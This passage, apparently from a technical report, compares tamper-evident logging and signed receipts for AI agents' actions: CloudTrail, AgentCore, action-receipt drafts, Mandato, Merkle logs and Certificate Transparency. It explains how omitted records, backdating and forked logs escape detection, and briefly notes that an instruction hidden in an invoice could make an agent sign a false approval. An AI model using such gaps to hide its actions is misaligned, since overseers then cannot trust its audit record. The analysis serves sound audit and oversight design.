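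AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* claims that the feature makes it computationally infeasible to modify, delete or forge log files "without detection". This qualification matters because the customer can still delete the files from its own bucket. To make deletion harder, AWS suggests using the MFA Delete setting for the digests.

### Events that CloudTrail does not record by default

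CloudTrail distinguishes *management events*, such as creating or deleting a resource, from *data events*, which are operations on or within a resource. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* states that trails record management events by default but not data events. The customer has to enable data events for each type of resource and pays extra for them.

This default excludes much of what an agent does. The excluded events listed in AWS's *Logging data events* include reading, writing and deleting files in S3, changing items in the DynamoDB database, and using the browser and code interpreter that AWS offers for agents. An operator can therefore present a CloudTrail log that has valid signatures and no gaps but contains no agent actions. A verifier needs to know which events the trail was set to record throughout the period the log covers.

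Enabling CloudTrail data events for the bucket that holds the harness's log would give the verifier AWS's own record of when each file was uploaded. A harness that invented r4 a week after the payment could backdate it, but CloudTrail would show when the file arrived. Entries in CloudTrail's log files are in no particular order, so the verifier has to sort them by time.

### Tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

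AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, includes a gateway through which an agent can call its tools. Each call is a CloudTrail data event named *InvokeGateway*. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types*, CloudTrail does not record these events by default. CloudTrail also offers a separate event history that AWS calls immutable, but it covers only management events from the past 90 days. This history could show that someone created or deleted the gateway, but not that the agent used it to pay an invoice.

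If the invoice agent made its payment through this gateway with data events enabled, CloudTrail would record the time, the tool's name, an identifier for the caller, and whether the tool reported an error, but not the amount or account number. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* shows a sample entry for a successful call in which "REDACTED" replaces both the arguments and the result, with no hash of either.

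AWS can support a claim that the payment tool ran at a certain time, but not that it paid €12,400 to the right account. The entry would help a verifier who suspects an omission, because CloudTrail would record an extra call to the payment tool even if the harness left it out of its own log. The entry would not expose a false account number in r5. If the agent paid by a route that bypasses the gateway, no such entry would exist.

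AgentCore also sends metrics, logs and traces of gateway activity to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, although customers have to configure the logs first, according to AWS's *AgentCore generated gateway observability data*. CloudTrail's digests list only CloudTrail's own log files, so their signatures do not protect this monitoring data. The OpenTelemetry standard describes what a trace should contain, but an operator can still edit an unsigned trace after exporting it. The same is true of an audit file from any agent platform unless the provider signs it or sends it directly to the verifier.

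### Ledger databases and services that close

A ledger database keeps the history of every change to its data and uses hashes to let users check that nobody has rewritten that history. Amazon offered one as a managed service, the Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), until AWS ended support for it on 31 July 2025. AWS proposed Aurora PostgreSQL as a replacement for audit uses, but Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, points out that Aurora has detailed audit logging but no cryptographic verification. Vanhove works for Microsoft and was promoting its competing product, the ledger feature of the Azure SQL database, which remains an option for customers who want a managed ledger.

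AWS also closed CloudTrail Lake, a service for storing and analysing audit logs, to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. Existing customers can still use it.

Agent logs that an operator has to keep for many years may therefore outlast the service that verifies them. For CloudTrail, the operator can prepare by saving the public keys for the whole period along with the logs and digests. It also needs to save the newest digest's signature separately, because S3 stores that signature in the file's metadata and a downloaded copy does not include it. Each earlier signature is in the digest that follows. With these files, a verifier can check the chain without connecting to AWS. The verifier still needs some assurance that the saved public keys came from AWS, since an operator could generate its own keys and sign a false chain with them.

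## Signed receipts for single actions

CloudTrail signs an hour's log files together, so a company that wants to prove one event to an outsider has to hand over a file that may describe many others. An action receipt is a record of one action with its own signature. With receipts, the company in the invoice example could show r5, the payment record, to the paper supplier and keep the other seven records private.

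Several developers have published receipt formats as Internet-Drafts. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a small format with nine fields. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a larger one called Acta, with six types of receipt. Sahu's draft is in its first version and Farley's is in its fourth, both dated August 2026. Both are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed, and each author works for a company whose software uses the format.

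### The parts of a receipt

| Part | Sahu | Farley, access decision receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Optional names for the agent and user | No name, only an optional trust level and session identifier |
| Tool | Name of the action | Name of the tool |
| Arguments | Any details the signer chooses, such as a hash | Optional hash |
| Policy decision | Among the details | Allow, deny, rate limit or require approval, with an optional hash of the policy |
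| Outcome | Success or failure | None |
| Time | Signer's clock | Signer's clock |
| Previous receipt | Hash, mandatory after the first receipt | Optional hash |
| Signature | Ed25519 signature and public key | Signature, algorithm and key identifier |

The signer fills in every field, so a valid signature does not prove that any of them are true. Sahu points out that the names of the agent and user are only the signer's claims unless an outside identity system backs them.

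Sahu and Farley both want to keep raw arguments out of receipts, because receipts may be shared more widely and kept longer than ordinary logs. Sahu recommends hashes, and Farley forbids raw arguments altogether. But Farley lets the signer attach the first 256 characters of a tool's input to its hash, which could reveal the amount and account number in a payment call. The hash has no salt, so someone could also discover a short input by hashing guesses and comparing the results. An optional mode gives each field its own salt and lets the company reveal fields one at a time.

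The signer computes Farley's policy hash by hashing each policy file, listing the file names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashing the list. A verifier who has the published files can recompute the hash and read the rules the signer claims to have applied.

Sahu computes the link to the previous receipt from the exact bytes of the stored line, so this step needs no canonical form. The link covers the previous receipt's signature and any extra fields a company added to the format, but the signature does not cover those fields. Because no later receipt links to the last one, an intruder could change an extra field in it and every check would still succeed.

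### Checking a receipt offline

A verifier can check either format without contacting the company. For r5 in Sahu's format, the steps are:

1. Check that r5 has all the required fields.
2. Rebuild the signed bytes by putting the fields in the prescribed order and leaving out the signature, the public key and any extra fields.
3. Check the signature against these bytes, using the public key in r5.
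4. Hash the line that contains r4 and compare the result with the link in r5.
5. Compare the public key in r5 with a copy from another source.

Sahu's draft includes test data for this procedure. Changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts invalidates that receipt's signature and breaks the second receipt's link to it.

A supplier who has only r5 must skip step 4. Skipping step 5 is unsafe for any verifier, because anyone can generate a key pair, sign an invented payment and put the matching public key in the receipt, which then passes the first three checks. Farley forbids verifiers to rely on a key in a receipt unless a trusted outside source confirms it. He added this rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the problem.

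An offline verifier may also not know that someone has since stolen the private key. The thief can sign new receipts with old dates, so Farley treats every receipt signed with a stolen key as suspect. If an outside party timestamped a receipt before the theft, the timestamp would show that the receipt is older than the forgeries.

### Who holds the signing key

A signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the content, so a receipt's value depends mostly on who holds that key.

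| Key holder | What a valid signature on r5 proves | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Someone with access to the agent's key signed r5 | The agent, anyone who manipulates it, and the operator |
| Harness | The harness, or someone with its key, described the call this way | The operator, an intruder on the machine, and the agent if its tools can reach the key |
| Separate executor | The program that sends payments, or someone with its key, reported this call | The operator, and an intruder who breaks into the executor |
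| Outside signing service | The service received this record, or its hash | The service |
| Tool's server (the bank) | The bank confirms the instruction and the result | The bank |
| Both sides of the call | The company sent the request and the bank answered it | The company and the bank together |

A language model cannot compute a signature by itself, so "the agent's key" means a key that the agent's tools can use. An instruction hidden in an invoice could lead the agent to sign a receipt for an approval that nobody gave. Moving the key to the harness prevents this only if the agent's tools cannot read the harness's files or memory.

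A separate executor is a program that holds both the signing key and the bank password. The agent and the harness can send it payment requests, but they can't pay or sign without it. Sahu has a similar arrangement in mind, in which the signer is the program that enforces policy next to the agent. This protects well against a manipulated agent but does little against the operator, which runs the executor and can make it sign anything. Putting the key in a hardware module that never releases it doesn't change this, because the operator can still send the module false records to sign.

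*The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), another Internet-Draft, lists a signature among the protections that place evidence outside the control of the system that produced the log. A signature does this only if someone else already has the receipt. If the supplier received r5 on the day of the payment, the company can't later deny having signed it. But a company that holds its own key can sign a different r5 for the auditor.

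With Asqav, a Python package and online service, an outside company holds the signing key. The customer's software sends each record to Asqav's servers, which sign it and link it to the agent's previous record. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, tells its users that with Asqav "the recorded party cannot forge or backdate its own record". This is right about later changes, since the operator would need Asqav's key to sign a replacement, but the operator can send a false record in the first place and receive a valid signature on it. By default, the cloud service receives only a hash of the payment details, with labels such as the names of the tool and the model.

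The package can also store records locally and send them later. Because Asqav holds the key, these records presumably have no valid signature until the service receives them, and anyone with access to the machine can edit or delete them before then.

A receipt from the bank is much stronger evidence against the operator, because the operator cannot forge the bank's signature. The bank can confirm that it paid €12,400 to a certain account, but it doesn't know about the agent's task or the manager's approval. Bank receipts also don't help with r2 and r6, because the company runs the database and the accounts itself. The operator can also withhold any bank receipt it finds inconvenient.

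Signatures from both sides would connect the bank's knowledge with the company's:

1. The executor signs the payment request, which contains a new identifier.
2. The bank checks the signature, makes the payment, and signs a reply containing the confirmation number and the hash of the request.
3. Both sides keep the request and the reply.

The company then can't deny sending the request, and the bank can't deny sending the reply. If the reply gets lost, the company has only its own signature, but the bank has both.

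Farley's format has an optional field for matching receipts from two systems that evaluated the same action. Each system hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, the required permission and the time. In one test, eight receipts from two policy systems matched. However, the hash leaves out the arguments, so a receipt for €12,400 and one for €21,400 could match. Both systems also have to use exactly the same time, because a difference of one millisecond would change the hash.

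### When the program crashes before signing

If the executor signs r5 only after the bank has paid, a crash in between leaves the payment out of the log. The executor can avoid this by writing two records, much as Sharif's format requires of high-risk systems that move money:

1. Before the call, it signs an *intent record* with an identifier and the hash of the arguments, and waits until the disk has stored it.
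2. It sends the payment request with the same identifier.
3. After the bank replies, it signs a *completion record* with the result and the hash of the intent record.

| Time of the crash | Records in the log | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disk stores the intent record | None | Not made |
| After the intent record, before the call | Intent | Not made |
| After the bank pays, before the completion record | Intent | Made |
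| After the completion record | Intent and completion | Made |

If an intent record has no completion record, the payment may or may not have happened. But the executor and the verifier can see that something is missing, and they can use the identifier in the intent record to ask the bank about the payment. The executor can then add a record of the bank's answer.

If the executor retries the payment after restarting, it may pay the supplier twice, unless the bank recognises the repeated identifier and ignores the duplicate. Asqav warns that its receipts do not prove that an action ran, or that it ran only once, because a retry produces another receipt.

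Farley separates permission from execution for a similar reason. A receipt marked "allow" proves only that the policy permitted the payment, so a deployment needs another receipt afterwards to record the payment itself. Farley warns that a reviewer might otherwise infer from the permission that an action happened, or infer from a missing execution receipt that the policy blocked it. His draft defines no separate type for the later receipt and distinguishes it by fields such as the tool's running time. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes another format, and its August revision treats any physical effect of an action as a further claim.

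Other formats make intent records awkward. Sahu requires a true-or-false success field in every receipt, and Clifford requires a field in every decision for whether the action ran. Neither field has a value for "not yet known". A developer could work around this in Sahu's format by defining intent and completion as different kinds of action.

Intent records are mainly useful against accidents. An operator who wants to hide a payment can leave out both records, or delete an unfinished intent record if it is the last in the chain. The operator could also stage a crash to keep an embarrassing result out of the log, although the verifier would then know from the intent record to check with the bank.

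### Mandato and signed authorisations

The receipt for r4 records that the finance manager approved the payment, but the harness or the executor signed the receipt. Many systems do not even record the approver's name. Clifford cites a survey of five systems by other developers that perform or control actions. Four did not identify the person who approved an action, and the survey was inconclusive about the fifth.

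Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes that the person who gives an agent its authority should sign that authority. Mandato is a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It compares every tool call with a signed document called a mandate, which Racioppi models on the contract of the same name in Italian civil law:

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

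P is the person or organisation giving the authority, A is the agent, and σ_P is P's signature over all the other fields. Σ is a list of permissions, Γ contains conditions such as permitted hours, V is the validity period, and D states whether the agent may pass on its authority. An agent that passes it on can only narrow it.

Each permission in Σ names a tool, limits its arguments, may set a quota, and has one of three levels of oversight: *auto*, *confirm* or *forbid*. The finance manager might sign a permission for payments of up to €15,000 to listed suppliers, with a quota of €50,000 a month and the level *confirm*. When the agent requests the €12,400 payment, Mandato applies this rule:

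- PERMIT if an applicable permission is marked *auto*
- ESCALATE to a person if an applicable permission is marked *confirm*
- DENY in all other cases

A permission applies only if the signatures are valid and the call meets every limit and condition. The decision does not involve a language model, so a verifier with the mandate and the arguments can repeat it. But as written, the rule permits a call if any applicable permission is marked *auto*, even if another is marked *forbid*. So the manager could not use *forbid* to make an exception to a broader permission.

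The signed mandate prevents an administrator from inventing authority the manager never gave, as long as the administrator cannot use the manager's key. It is weaker evidence against the company as a whole, because the manager could sign a mandate after the payment and backdate it. Racioppi describes signatures on mandates, their withdrawal and approvals given after the event, but not on a manager's confirmation of a single call, so a verifier would still depend on the gateway's record for r4.

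Mandato links its decision records in a hash chain instead of signing each one. At intervals, it signs a checkpoint that commits to the records so far and obtains an outside timestamp for the checkpoint. Each record refers to the exact mandate behind the decision. Racioppi defines a record as including the call and the decision but not the result, although he writes elsewhere that the gateway logs results.

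Racioppi says Mandato is unfinished, and he reports no measurements. He aims to keep the added delay below 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of calls that need no confirmation.

### Receipts that nobody created

In Help Net Security's *Asqav*, the package's author, João André Gomes Marques, explains that if someone alters an entry "or tries to omit one, the chain breaks and verification fails". Whether this is true depends on when the omission happens:

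| | Someone deletes r5 after signing | Nobody ever creates r5 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt before r6 in the log | r4 | r4 |
| Link stored in r6 | Hash of r5 | Hash of r4 |
| Verifier's result | Mismatch | Match |

Gomes Marques is right about a receipt deleted from the middle of the chain. But if the harness makes the payment without sending a record to Asqav, the service links r6 to r4 and signs a valid chain. Consecutive numbers would not reveal the omission, because the service can only number the records it receives.

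Deleting receipts from the end of the chain also leaves a valid chain. Asqav's own copies could reveal the deletion, but an offline verifier would not see them. Farley and Sahu both acknowledge these limits. Sahu writes that "actions that were never recorded leave no trace". Toraman proposes registering receipts with an outside transparency service, which addresses deletion from the end of the chain but still requires a receipt to exist.

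Racioppi makes the more ambitious claim that an auditor can verify Mandato's completeness "without trusting the operator". He argues that every tool call has to pass through the gateway because the tools' servers accept connections only from the gateway's key. This would stop an agent from avoiding the log. But the operator runs the gateway and holds that key, so it could use the key in another program to pay the supplier without creating a record. The agent might also have tools that don't use MCP.

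Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress records before the next checkpoint and suggests more frequent checkpoints or a second signer. More frequent checkpoints give the operator less time to remove a record, but they cannot reveal a call that was never logged.

To test completeness, he plans to restart the gateway and interrupt its decision service, then compare the log with the calls that the tools' servers observed. He expects to find a record for every call. The test would cover equipment failures but not cheating by an operator. It also relies on the servers' observations to find missing records, and an auditor with only the log and its checkpoints would not have those observations.

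### The size of post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from the public key. Whoever controlled the computer could then forge receipts in the company's name and backdate them to 2026, which matters if the company must keep its logs for many years. Asqav therefore signs with ML-DSA-65, an algorithm that NIST standardised in FIPS 204 to resist such attacks. Farley also recommends ML-DSA-65 for new deployments, although Ed25519 is the only algorithm he requires verifiers to support.

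The main drawback is size. An Ed25519 signature takes up 64 bytes and an ML-DSA-65 signature 3,309 bytes, about 52 times as much. JSON can't hold raw bytes, so receipts encode the signature as text, which makes it longer. Farley uses hexadecimal digits, and Asqav uses the more compact base64 encoding.

| Signatures for a million actions | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 64 MB | 3.3 GB |
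| Base64 | 88 MB | 4.4 GB |
| Hexadecimal | 128 MB | 6.6 GB |

In base64, a million ML-DSA-65 signatures would take five to nine times as much space as a million unsigned records in Sharif's format. Signing separate intent and completion records would double the figures in the table. The total is still a modest amount of storage for a company, but the signatures make each receipt several times larger to send and keep.

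Different choices of algorithm and encoding also make it harder to check receipts with independent software. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) adapts Farley's format for Asqav. It too is an individual submission, and its ninth version appeared on 31 August 2026. The profile requires the hash chain and an outside timestamp, but computes the links between receipts differently from Farley's format. Gomes Marques warns that a verifier without support for ML-DSA-65 will not validate receipts that use it.

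A company can save space by signing each receipt with Ed25519 and adding an ML-DSA-65 signature only to every thousandth hash in the chain. A million actions would then need 3.3 megabytes of raw ML-DSA-65 signatures. The hashes would protect the receipts in between, since Farley estimates that even a quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps to find an input that matches a given SHA-256 hash. But the supplier could no longer rule out a quantum forgery of r5 from that receipt alone. The company would have to hand over every later receipt up to the next ML-DSA-65 signature, which could reveal 999 other actions to prove one payment.

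## Merkle-tree logs and their proofs

A Merkle tree lets a company sign a thousand receipts at once and still prove one payment without revealing the others. The company arranges the hashes of the receipts in a tree and signs the single hash at the top. It can then use that signature and at most ten hashes to prove that receipt r5 is among them.

### Building the tree

In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define such a tree for Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates. In the invoice run, the harness would first hash each record to get a leaf:

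ℓ_i = H(0x00 ‖ r_i)

It would then join neighbouring hashes in pairs, level by level, until only the root remains:

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that mark leaves and inner nodes. For eight records, the tree looks like this, with n45 standing for the hash that covers r4 and r5:

```
                  root
             /            \
         n03                n47
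        /    \            /    \
     n01      n23      n45      n67
     / \      / \      / \      / \
    r0  r1   r2  r3   r4  r5   r6  r7
```

Changing one character of r5 changes ℓ5, n45, n47 and the root. The root therefore commits to all eight records and their order, as the last hash of a chain does. The operator signs the root together with the number of records, and this signed statement is the log's checkpoint.

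### Proving that r5 is in the log

Suppose the paper supplier has r5 and the checkpoint. The company sends an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: ℓ4, n67 and n03. The supplier recomputes the root:

1. ℓ5 = H(0x00 ‖ r5)
2. n45 = H(0x01 ‖ ℓ4 ‖ ℓ5)
3. n47 = H(0x01 ‖ n45 ‖ n67)
4. root = H(0x01 ‖ n03 ‖ n47)

If the result matches the signed root, r5 is in the log at position 5. The position and the log's size determine whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right.

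The supplier learns almost nothing about the other records, except that it could check guesses at the wording of r4 against ℓ4 if r4 contains no salt.

### Proving that two checkpoints agree

Suppose an auditor received a checkpoint just after the payment, when the log had six records, and another at the end of the run. The operator can use a *consistency proof* to show that the first six records are the same in both. The proof consists of n45, n67 and n03, and the auditor makes two calculations:

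- H(0x01 ‖ n03 ‖ n45), which must equal the six-record root
- H(0x01 ‖ n03 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ n45 ‖ n67)), which must equal the eight-record root

Both calculations use the same n03 and n45, so both roots commit to the same records r0 to r5. This rules out any edit, deletion, insertion or reordering among those six records after the first checkpoint, including cutting the log back to r4 and continuing from there. The auditor can check this without seeing any records. The proof doesn't protect r6 and r7, which the operator could have changed before signing the second checkpoint.

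### How proofs grow with the log

An inclusion proof for a log of n records contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, because each level of the tree adds one. Laurie and colleagues give a limit of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 for a consistency proof. With 32-byte hashes, the sizes are:

| Records in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Hash chain, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 16 kilobytes |
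| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 16 megabytes |
| 100 million | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 1.6 gigabytes |

The last column assumes that the verifier holds only the chain's newest hash and wants to check a random record, which requires going through every later link. It also assumes that each link uses a record's hash. If the links use the records themselves, as in the invoice run's chain, the operator must hand over every later record in full.

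### Prefixes and odd numbers of records

Without the prefixes, n45 would be H(ℓ4 ‖ ℓ5), which is also the leaf hash of a 64-byte "record" consisting of ℓ4 followed by ℓ5. The operator could present this string as a logged record, or claim that the root covers four such strings instead of eight real records. A verifier who expects JSON would reject these strings, and one who knows the log's true size would notice that the proof is too short. The prefixes make these checks unnecessary because the hash input for a leaf always starts with a different byte from that for an inner node.

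Another ambiguity can arise when the number of records is not a power of two. In a log of seven records, r6 has no partner, and a designer might pair it with a copy of itself. The log would then have the same root as an eight-record log in which r6 appears twice.

Copying inner nodes is worse. In a log that ends with r5, the nodes directly above the leaves are n01, n23 and n45. If the harness joins n45 to a copy of n45, the root also matches a log in which the manager approves the payment twice and the company pays €12,400 twice. The root alone would not show which log the operator signed, but a checkpoint that includes the number of records would.

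Laurie and colleagues avoid copies by splitting n records at the largest power of two below n, so a seven-record tree has four records on the left and three on the right. The leaf for r6 has no sibling at its own level, so it moves up a level and is paired with n45.

### Crosby and Wallach's logger

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, showed how to use such a tree to detect tampering by a dishonest log server. They assume the server may be dishonest from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey's evolving keys protect only records that an honest machine wrote before a break-in. Clients send events to the server, which returns a signed checkpoint after each one. Auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, collect the checkpoints and demand inclusion and consistency proofs.

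They tested a prototype on one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor. They recorded four million system events from thirteen departmental servers over 106 hours, then replayed them 20 times to build a log of 80 million events.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding events, with a signature for each | 1,750 per second |
| Adding events, with signatures computed elsewhere | 10,500 per second |
| Average inclusion proof, any event | 3,100 bytes |
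| Average inclusion proof, newest 5 million events | 2,400 bytes |
| Generating inclusion proofs for the newest 5 million events | 8,600 per second |
| Generating inclusion proofs for events anywhere in the log | 32 per second |

A bare path of 27 hashes, at 20 bytes each, would take only 540 bytes. The proofs are larger partly because every node also has 20 bytes of searchable attributes, and because a proof can include up to twice as many nodes. Proofs for old events were slow because the log no longer fitted in memory, so the server had to fetch hashes from disk.

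The attributes let an auditor check a search as well as a single record. Suppose each leaf includes the amount paid, and each inner node includes the larger of the two amounts below it. The auditor asks for all payments above €10,000. The server returns r5, along with ℓ4, n67 and n03, each marked with a maximum of zero. Since the hashes also cover the attributes, the auditor can confirm that the server omitted no payment above €10,000. The answer covers only what is in the log, and an auditor can detect a wrong amount on a leaf only by checking the leaf's record.

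The same method can prove that a log server deleted only what a policy allowed. In one test on the four-million-event log, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from a single server, which removed 98.08% of the events and 95.1% of the tree's nodes. The remaining hashes could still show that none of the deleted events came from that server. Auditors have to audit checkpoints from a deleted stretch before the deletion, because the log server can't produce proofs for them afterward.

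Crosby and Wallach trust clients to insert events correctly but do not trust the server. An agent's operator usually runs both the log and the harness, which is the client, so a verifier who distrusts the operator cannot assume that events were inserted correctly.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest precedent for this kind of log protects websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. Before 2013, an authority could issue a false certificate that attackers used against a few people, and nobody else might ever find out, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). Let's Encrypt is itself a certificate authority and also runs logs. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible:

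1. The authority submits a certificate to a log. The log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay.
2. The log adds the certificate and signs a *tree head*, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root. This is a checkpoint.
3. Browsers generally reject certificates that come without signed timestamps.
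4. Monitors read the new entries and look for certificates that a website's owner did not request.

Anyone who holds a signed timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one after the merge delay has passed, the timestamp is evidence that the log failed to include the certificate on time. An entry missing before then is not evidence of a failure. A log that receives no certificates during the period must still sign its unchanged root with a new time, much as CloudTrail delivers empty digests for hours with no activity.

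Certificate logging relies on two conditions that are usually missing for agents. First, browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which makes them nearly useless, but the bank would transfer the €12,400 whether or not r5 exists. Second, certificates are public, so any website owner can look for suspicious ones. An agent's records are mostly confidential, so outsiders could check the hashes but would not see a strange payment.

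### Tile-based logs and their cost

The IETF published the original design as RFC 6962 in 2013. RFC 9162 formally replaces it, but the main recent change is a separate design, the Static CT API. An RFC 6962 log computes its answer to each request for entries or proofs. A Static CT log instead stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, and verifiers download the tiles they need and assemble the proofs themselves. Any web server can deliver these files, and content delivery networks can cache them. *The Sunlight CT log* (Valsorda, 2023) specifies that the newer logs still issue timestamps and tree heads in the RFC 6962 format.

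Sunlight is the first software for such logs. It adds each certificate to the tree before returning the signed timestamp, so the merge delay is effectively zero. Let's Encrypt ran three Sunlight logs for a year with all of its own certificates, which are the majority of all publicly trusted certificates. A single server handled the writing for each log.

In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda puts the cost of his firm's log at $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. In June 2026, the log took up 314 gibibytes and used 400 to 800 megabits per second, while operators of RFC 6962 logs had reported using 1 to 2 gigabits per second. Valsorda designed the new system, known as static logs, but others have acted on similar conclusions. IPng Networks (2025), a small operator, had found the older logs too complex and expensive, and now runs static ones. In *End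 of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would close its older logs. Let's Encrypt now operates only static logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

The size of the saving is disputed. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes Let's Encrypt as saying that its older logs cost nearly seven figures a year. MerkleMap, which refuses to support the new design, argues that database infrastructure for the same work should cost at most $100,000 to $200,000 on AWS and less than $20,000 on dedicated hardware. If MerkleMap is right, much of the saving comes from cheaper hosting. Either estimate suggests that cost is not the obstacle to logging agents' actions, because the largest six-month certificate log so far has 1.93 billion entries, far more than most companies' agents would produce.

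Valsorda also warns that backups are useless for such a log. If an operator signed a checkpoint for eight records and then restored a backup with six, the log would lack r6 and r7, which the signed checkpoint covers. Adding new records in their place would make the next checkpoint inconsistent with the last. An auditor would see the same failure if someone had deleted the records deliberately.

### PunkGo, a Merkle log for agents

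*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the RFC 6962 tree to log the actions of agents on a user's own computer. Its system, PunkGo, is an ordinary program, although Zhang calls it a kernel. Only PunkGo can write to the log. Agents submit four kinds of action to PunkGo: *observe*, *create*, *mutate* and *execute*.

For the payment in r5, the agent would make the bank transfer itself and then submit an *execute* action. PunkGo would handle it as follows:

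1. Check that the agent has permission for this target and type of action.
2. Calculate the cost of the action in "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do.
3. Reserve that amount.
4. Check that the submission has the required fields, which include hashes of the input and output and the program's exit code.
5. Deduct the energy.
6. Add the event to the log and update the tree.
7. Return a receipt with the event's identifier, position and hash.

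PunkGo does not check whether the hashes correspond to real content or whether the transfer took place. Zhang says that PunkGo records what agents claim. He also claims completeness, but only for submitted actions that pass the permission and energy checks. PunkGo doesn't run the commands, so an agent with another way to reach the bank could make the transfer without submitting it.

Rejected actions leave no entry either, so an investigator could not see an agent repeatedly trying to open forbidden files. Zhang argues that deducting energy discourages such attempts, but in the sequence he describes, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action at step 1, before it reserves or deducts any.

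Users can also require a person's approval for certain actions. PunkGo then logs the request, waits for an answer and logs that too, which would be stronger evidence for r4 than a note from the harness. But an *execute* submission needs an output hash and an exit code, which exist only after the command has run. By then the payment has been made, so the manager's refusal would only keep the action's own record out of the log. To get approval first, the agent would have to submit a separate request before paying.

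Zhang tested PunkGo on a desktop computer with a 20-core Intel processor. Over 200 runs, the median time to log an action was 0.67 milliseconds for *observe* actions and about 1.27 milliseconds for the other types, so the eight invoice records would add roughly 10 milliseconds. PunkGo logged 390 to 450 actions per second. At 10,000 records, an inclusion proof had 14 hashes totaling 448 bytes, as the formula predicts.

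Generating that proof took 19 milliseconds because PunkGo loads every hash in the tree to find the 14 it needs. It also loads them all each time it adds a record, which made a test with 100,000 records impractical. The fault is in PunkGo's implementation, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 80 million events on much older hardware.

In a tampering test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five events directly in the database. The inclusion proof then failed against the original root. A user with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree and produce a new root that matches the altered event. Zhang excludes this adversary, and no outside party stores the roots yet. PunkGo can therefore protect its owner against an agent that cannot reach the database, but it offers little to a customer or court that distrusts the owner.

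### Proofs nobody requests and logs with two trees

A Merkle tree lets the operator prove efficiently that the log has not been altered, but this exposes tampering only if someone requests the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows that nobody will audit a checkpoint can tamper with the events it covers. They suggest that auditors could check a random sample. If auditors check 10% of checkpoints, an operator who falsifies one has a 90% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to about 12% for 20 falsified checkpoints and about 0.5% for 50. Sampling therefore works well against routine falsification but poorly against a single false payment. A customer who cares about one payment should request the proof for it and keep the checkpoint.

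Requesting proofs does not help against equivocation, because an operator can keep two trees and sign a root for each, and every proof within either tree is valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

If the supplier and the auditor had received different trees and compared checkpoints, they would find two signatures from the same key on different roots for a log of eight records. This would prove that the operator had equivocated, without either of them revealing a record. But they may not know of each other, so the comparison usually depends on an outside witness or a public place where the operator must publish its checkpoints.

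## Timestamps, outside witnesses and public blockchains

Suppose the company in the invoice example wants its supplier to believe that it has paid and its auditor to believe that it has not. It keeps two versions of the log, both starting with r0 to r4. In version A, r5 records the €12,400 payment. In version B, r5 records that the agent postponed the payment, and r6 and r7 contain a matching bookkeeping entry and email. The company signs a Merkle root for each version, then gives version A to the supplier and version B to the auditor. Neither recipient can detect this equivocation alone, because every proof within either version is valid.

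### Timestamps under RFC 3161

RFC 3161 is the internet standard for obtaining timestamps from an outside authority. The operator sends the authority the hash of a checkpoint and stores the signed token it returns. A verifier can later check the token against the checkpoint.

The auditor can detect version B from its timestamp if the company invents it later. When the auditor arrives six months after the payment, no honest authority will sign a token with the old date, so the company can offer only a recent timestamp or none. But a company that planned the deception could have had both versions timestamped on the day of the payment. The authority would have signed both hashes because it had no reason to connect them.

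A verifier must trust the authority's clock and its protection of the signing key. Racioppi uses RFC 3161 for Mandato's checkpoints and wants to move to *qualified* timestamps, which come from providers supervised under the EU's eIDAS regulation. The law would then presume that the checkpoint is intact, which would help the company in court against a claim that it altered version B after the timestamp, but the same presumption could apply to version A.

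### Verifiers who compare checkpoints

The supplier and the auditor can expose even a planned deception by exchanging checkpoints, a practice known as gossip. They will find that the company signed two different roots for a log of eight records. If the checkpoints covered different numbers of records, they would ask the company for a consistency proof, which it could not produce for a forked log.

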